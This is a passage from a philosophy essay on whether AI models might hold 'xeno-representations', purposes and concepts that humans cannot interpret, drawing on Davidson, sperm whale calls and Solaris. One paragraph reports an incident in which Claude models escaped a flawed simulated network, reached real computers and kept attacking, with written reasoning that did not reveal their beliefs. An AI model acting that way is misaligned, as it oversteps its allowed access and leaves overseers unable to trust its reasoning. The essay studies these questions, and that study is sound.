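They begin their argument that X might not be empty by counting properties. They treat a property of a model's internal states as a set of those states. Ten units that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, a number with 309 digits. Nobody could describe more than a tiny fraction of these. If there are infinitely many states, as in a mathematical idealisation, some properties have no finite description at all, because there are more sets of states than whole numbers but only as many finite descriptions as whole numbers.

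Nearly all these sets are arbitrary, as Pierucci and colleagues accept, and a model need not use any of them. The same count would apply to a human brain or a bucket of water. A real model is also a finite program, so any distinction it uses has at least one finite description, even if no human could follow it. The counting argument allows for xeno-representations but gives almost no evidence that they exist.

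A more useful part of the proposal separates finding an internal state from interpreting it. Under the proposal, researchers have identified a state when they can locate it, reproduce its pattern of activity, and change it with stable effects, even if they don't know what it means. To check that the effects are specific to that state, they would compare them with the effects of random changes of the same size and confirm the result on new data.

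Researchers have found a direction in models' internal activity that affects refusal. Removing it makes models refuse far fewer requests, and adding it makes them refuse more. The researchers already had the concept of refusal and went looking for it. A candidate xeno-representation would be equally stable and have equally reliable effects, but every attempt to label it would give a weak or inconsistent result.

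Pierucci and colleagues have not found a purpose beyond human interpretation. All their examples are hypothetical, such as a state that draws the model's activity towards the same region from apparently unrelated inputs, for no reason anyone can identify. They suggest that researchers keep finding familiar concepts because most interpretation methods start from a familiar concept. This is plausible, but researchers would also find mostly familiar concepts if models, which learn from human writing, contained little else.

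Sperm whale calls have a structure that biologists can describe but have not translated. The whales vary the rhythm and tempo of their calls and add ornaments to them, depending on context, but much of what the calls are for remains unknown. Biologists still have good reason to think that the whales are communicating, which counts against the quick argument that Davidson found unsatisfactory. But whales also eat, breed and look after their young, so biologists can interpret a good deal of a whale's life before they understand its calls.

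A system that writes fluent English can also be hard to interpret. Pierucci and colleagues describe incidents in which Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulated network, but a mistake in the set-up let them reach real computers. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it was not. Making the truth clearer did not reliably stop its attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues do not present this as a xeno-representation, but it is a problem for an interpreter like Davidson's, who starts from the sentences a speaker appears to hold true.

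### Finding a purpose without interpreting it

A state can affect behaviour without being a purpose or part of one. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a xeno-representation need not be a goal. If changing an unnamed state made a model choose different tools, researchers would have found a cause of its choices but not necessarily a purpose, since a loose wire can also affect what a machine does. To show a purpose, they would need evidence that the system adjusts its behaviour to bring something about.

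Suppose the scientists on Solaris measured a thousand features of each symmetriad and then disturbed fifty symmetriads. Each time, the ocean brought the measurements back to the same irregular region of possible values, using different movements for different disturbances. Nobody could say what the values in that region had in common. The scientists could map the region from the first twenty-five symmetriads and use it to predict where the measurements of the other twenty-five would return. This would help them avoid choosing a region that merely happened to fit, which would bring back the triviality problem.

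If the predictions succeeded, the scientists would have good evidence of goal-directed behaviour and would know, in one sense, what the ocean was doing. They could point to the region on a chart and say when the ocean had reached it. They would have "designated" its apparent goal, as Pierucci and colleagues use that word, but not interpreted it. Mantykoski discusses a community of colour-blind people in a similar position. They can't tell ripe strawberries from leaves by colour, but they notice that other people find strawberries remarkably easily. They could work out that those people were responding to a real difference without ever seeing it themselves.

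In this limited sense, an observer could detect a purpose without being able to identify it in human terms. Whether the symmetriads' behaviour amounts to purpose would still depend on what else purpose requires. On an organisational account, for example, the scientists would have to find out whether reaching the region helped the ocean maintain itself, which they could investigate without translating the behaviour into human terms.

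We can also discover an unfamiliar purpose by recognising the means used to pursue it, as we might by studying the gears of an alien machine. If the ocean does steady the planet's orbit, the scientists can understand why that would be useful to almost anything living there, even if they never learn what else the ocean wants to do. They can begin to apply the principle of charity here because the ocean seems to respond correctly to the pull of two suns.

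A purpose that offered neither clue would be much harder to detect. The ocean would be pursuing it by means that nobody recognised as means, towards an outcome that nobody could identify by any measurement, and no beings with better access to it could tell us about it. The scientists would have no more reason to ascribe that purpose to the ocean than to a storm on Earth. Davidson's argument supports their refusal to ascribe it, but to conclude that the ocean has no purpose, they would also have to believe that having a purpose consists in being interpretable as having one.
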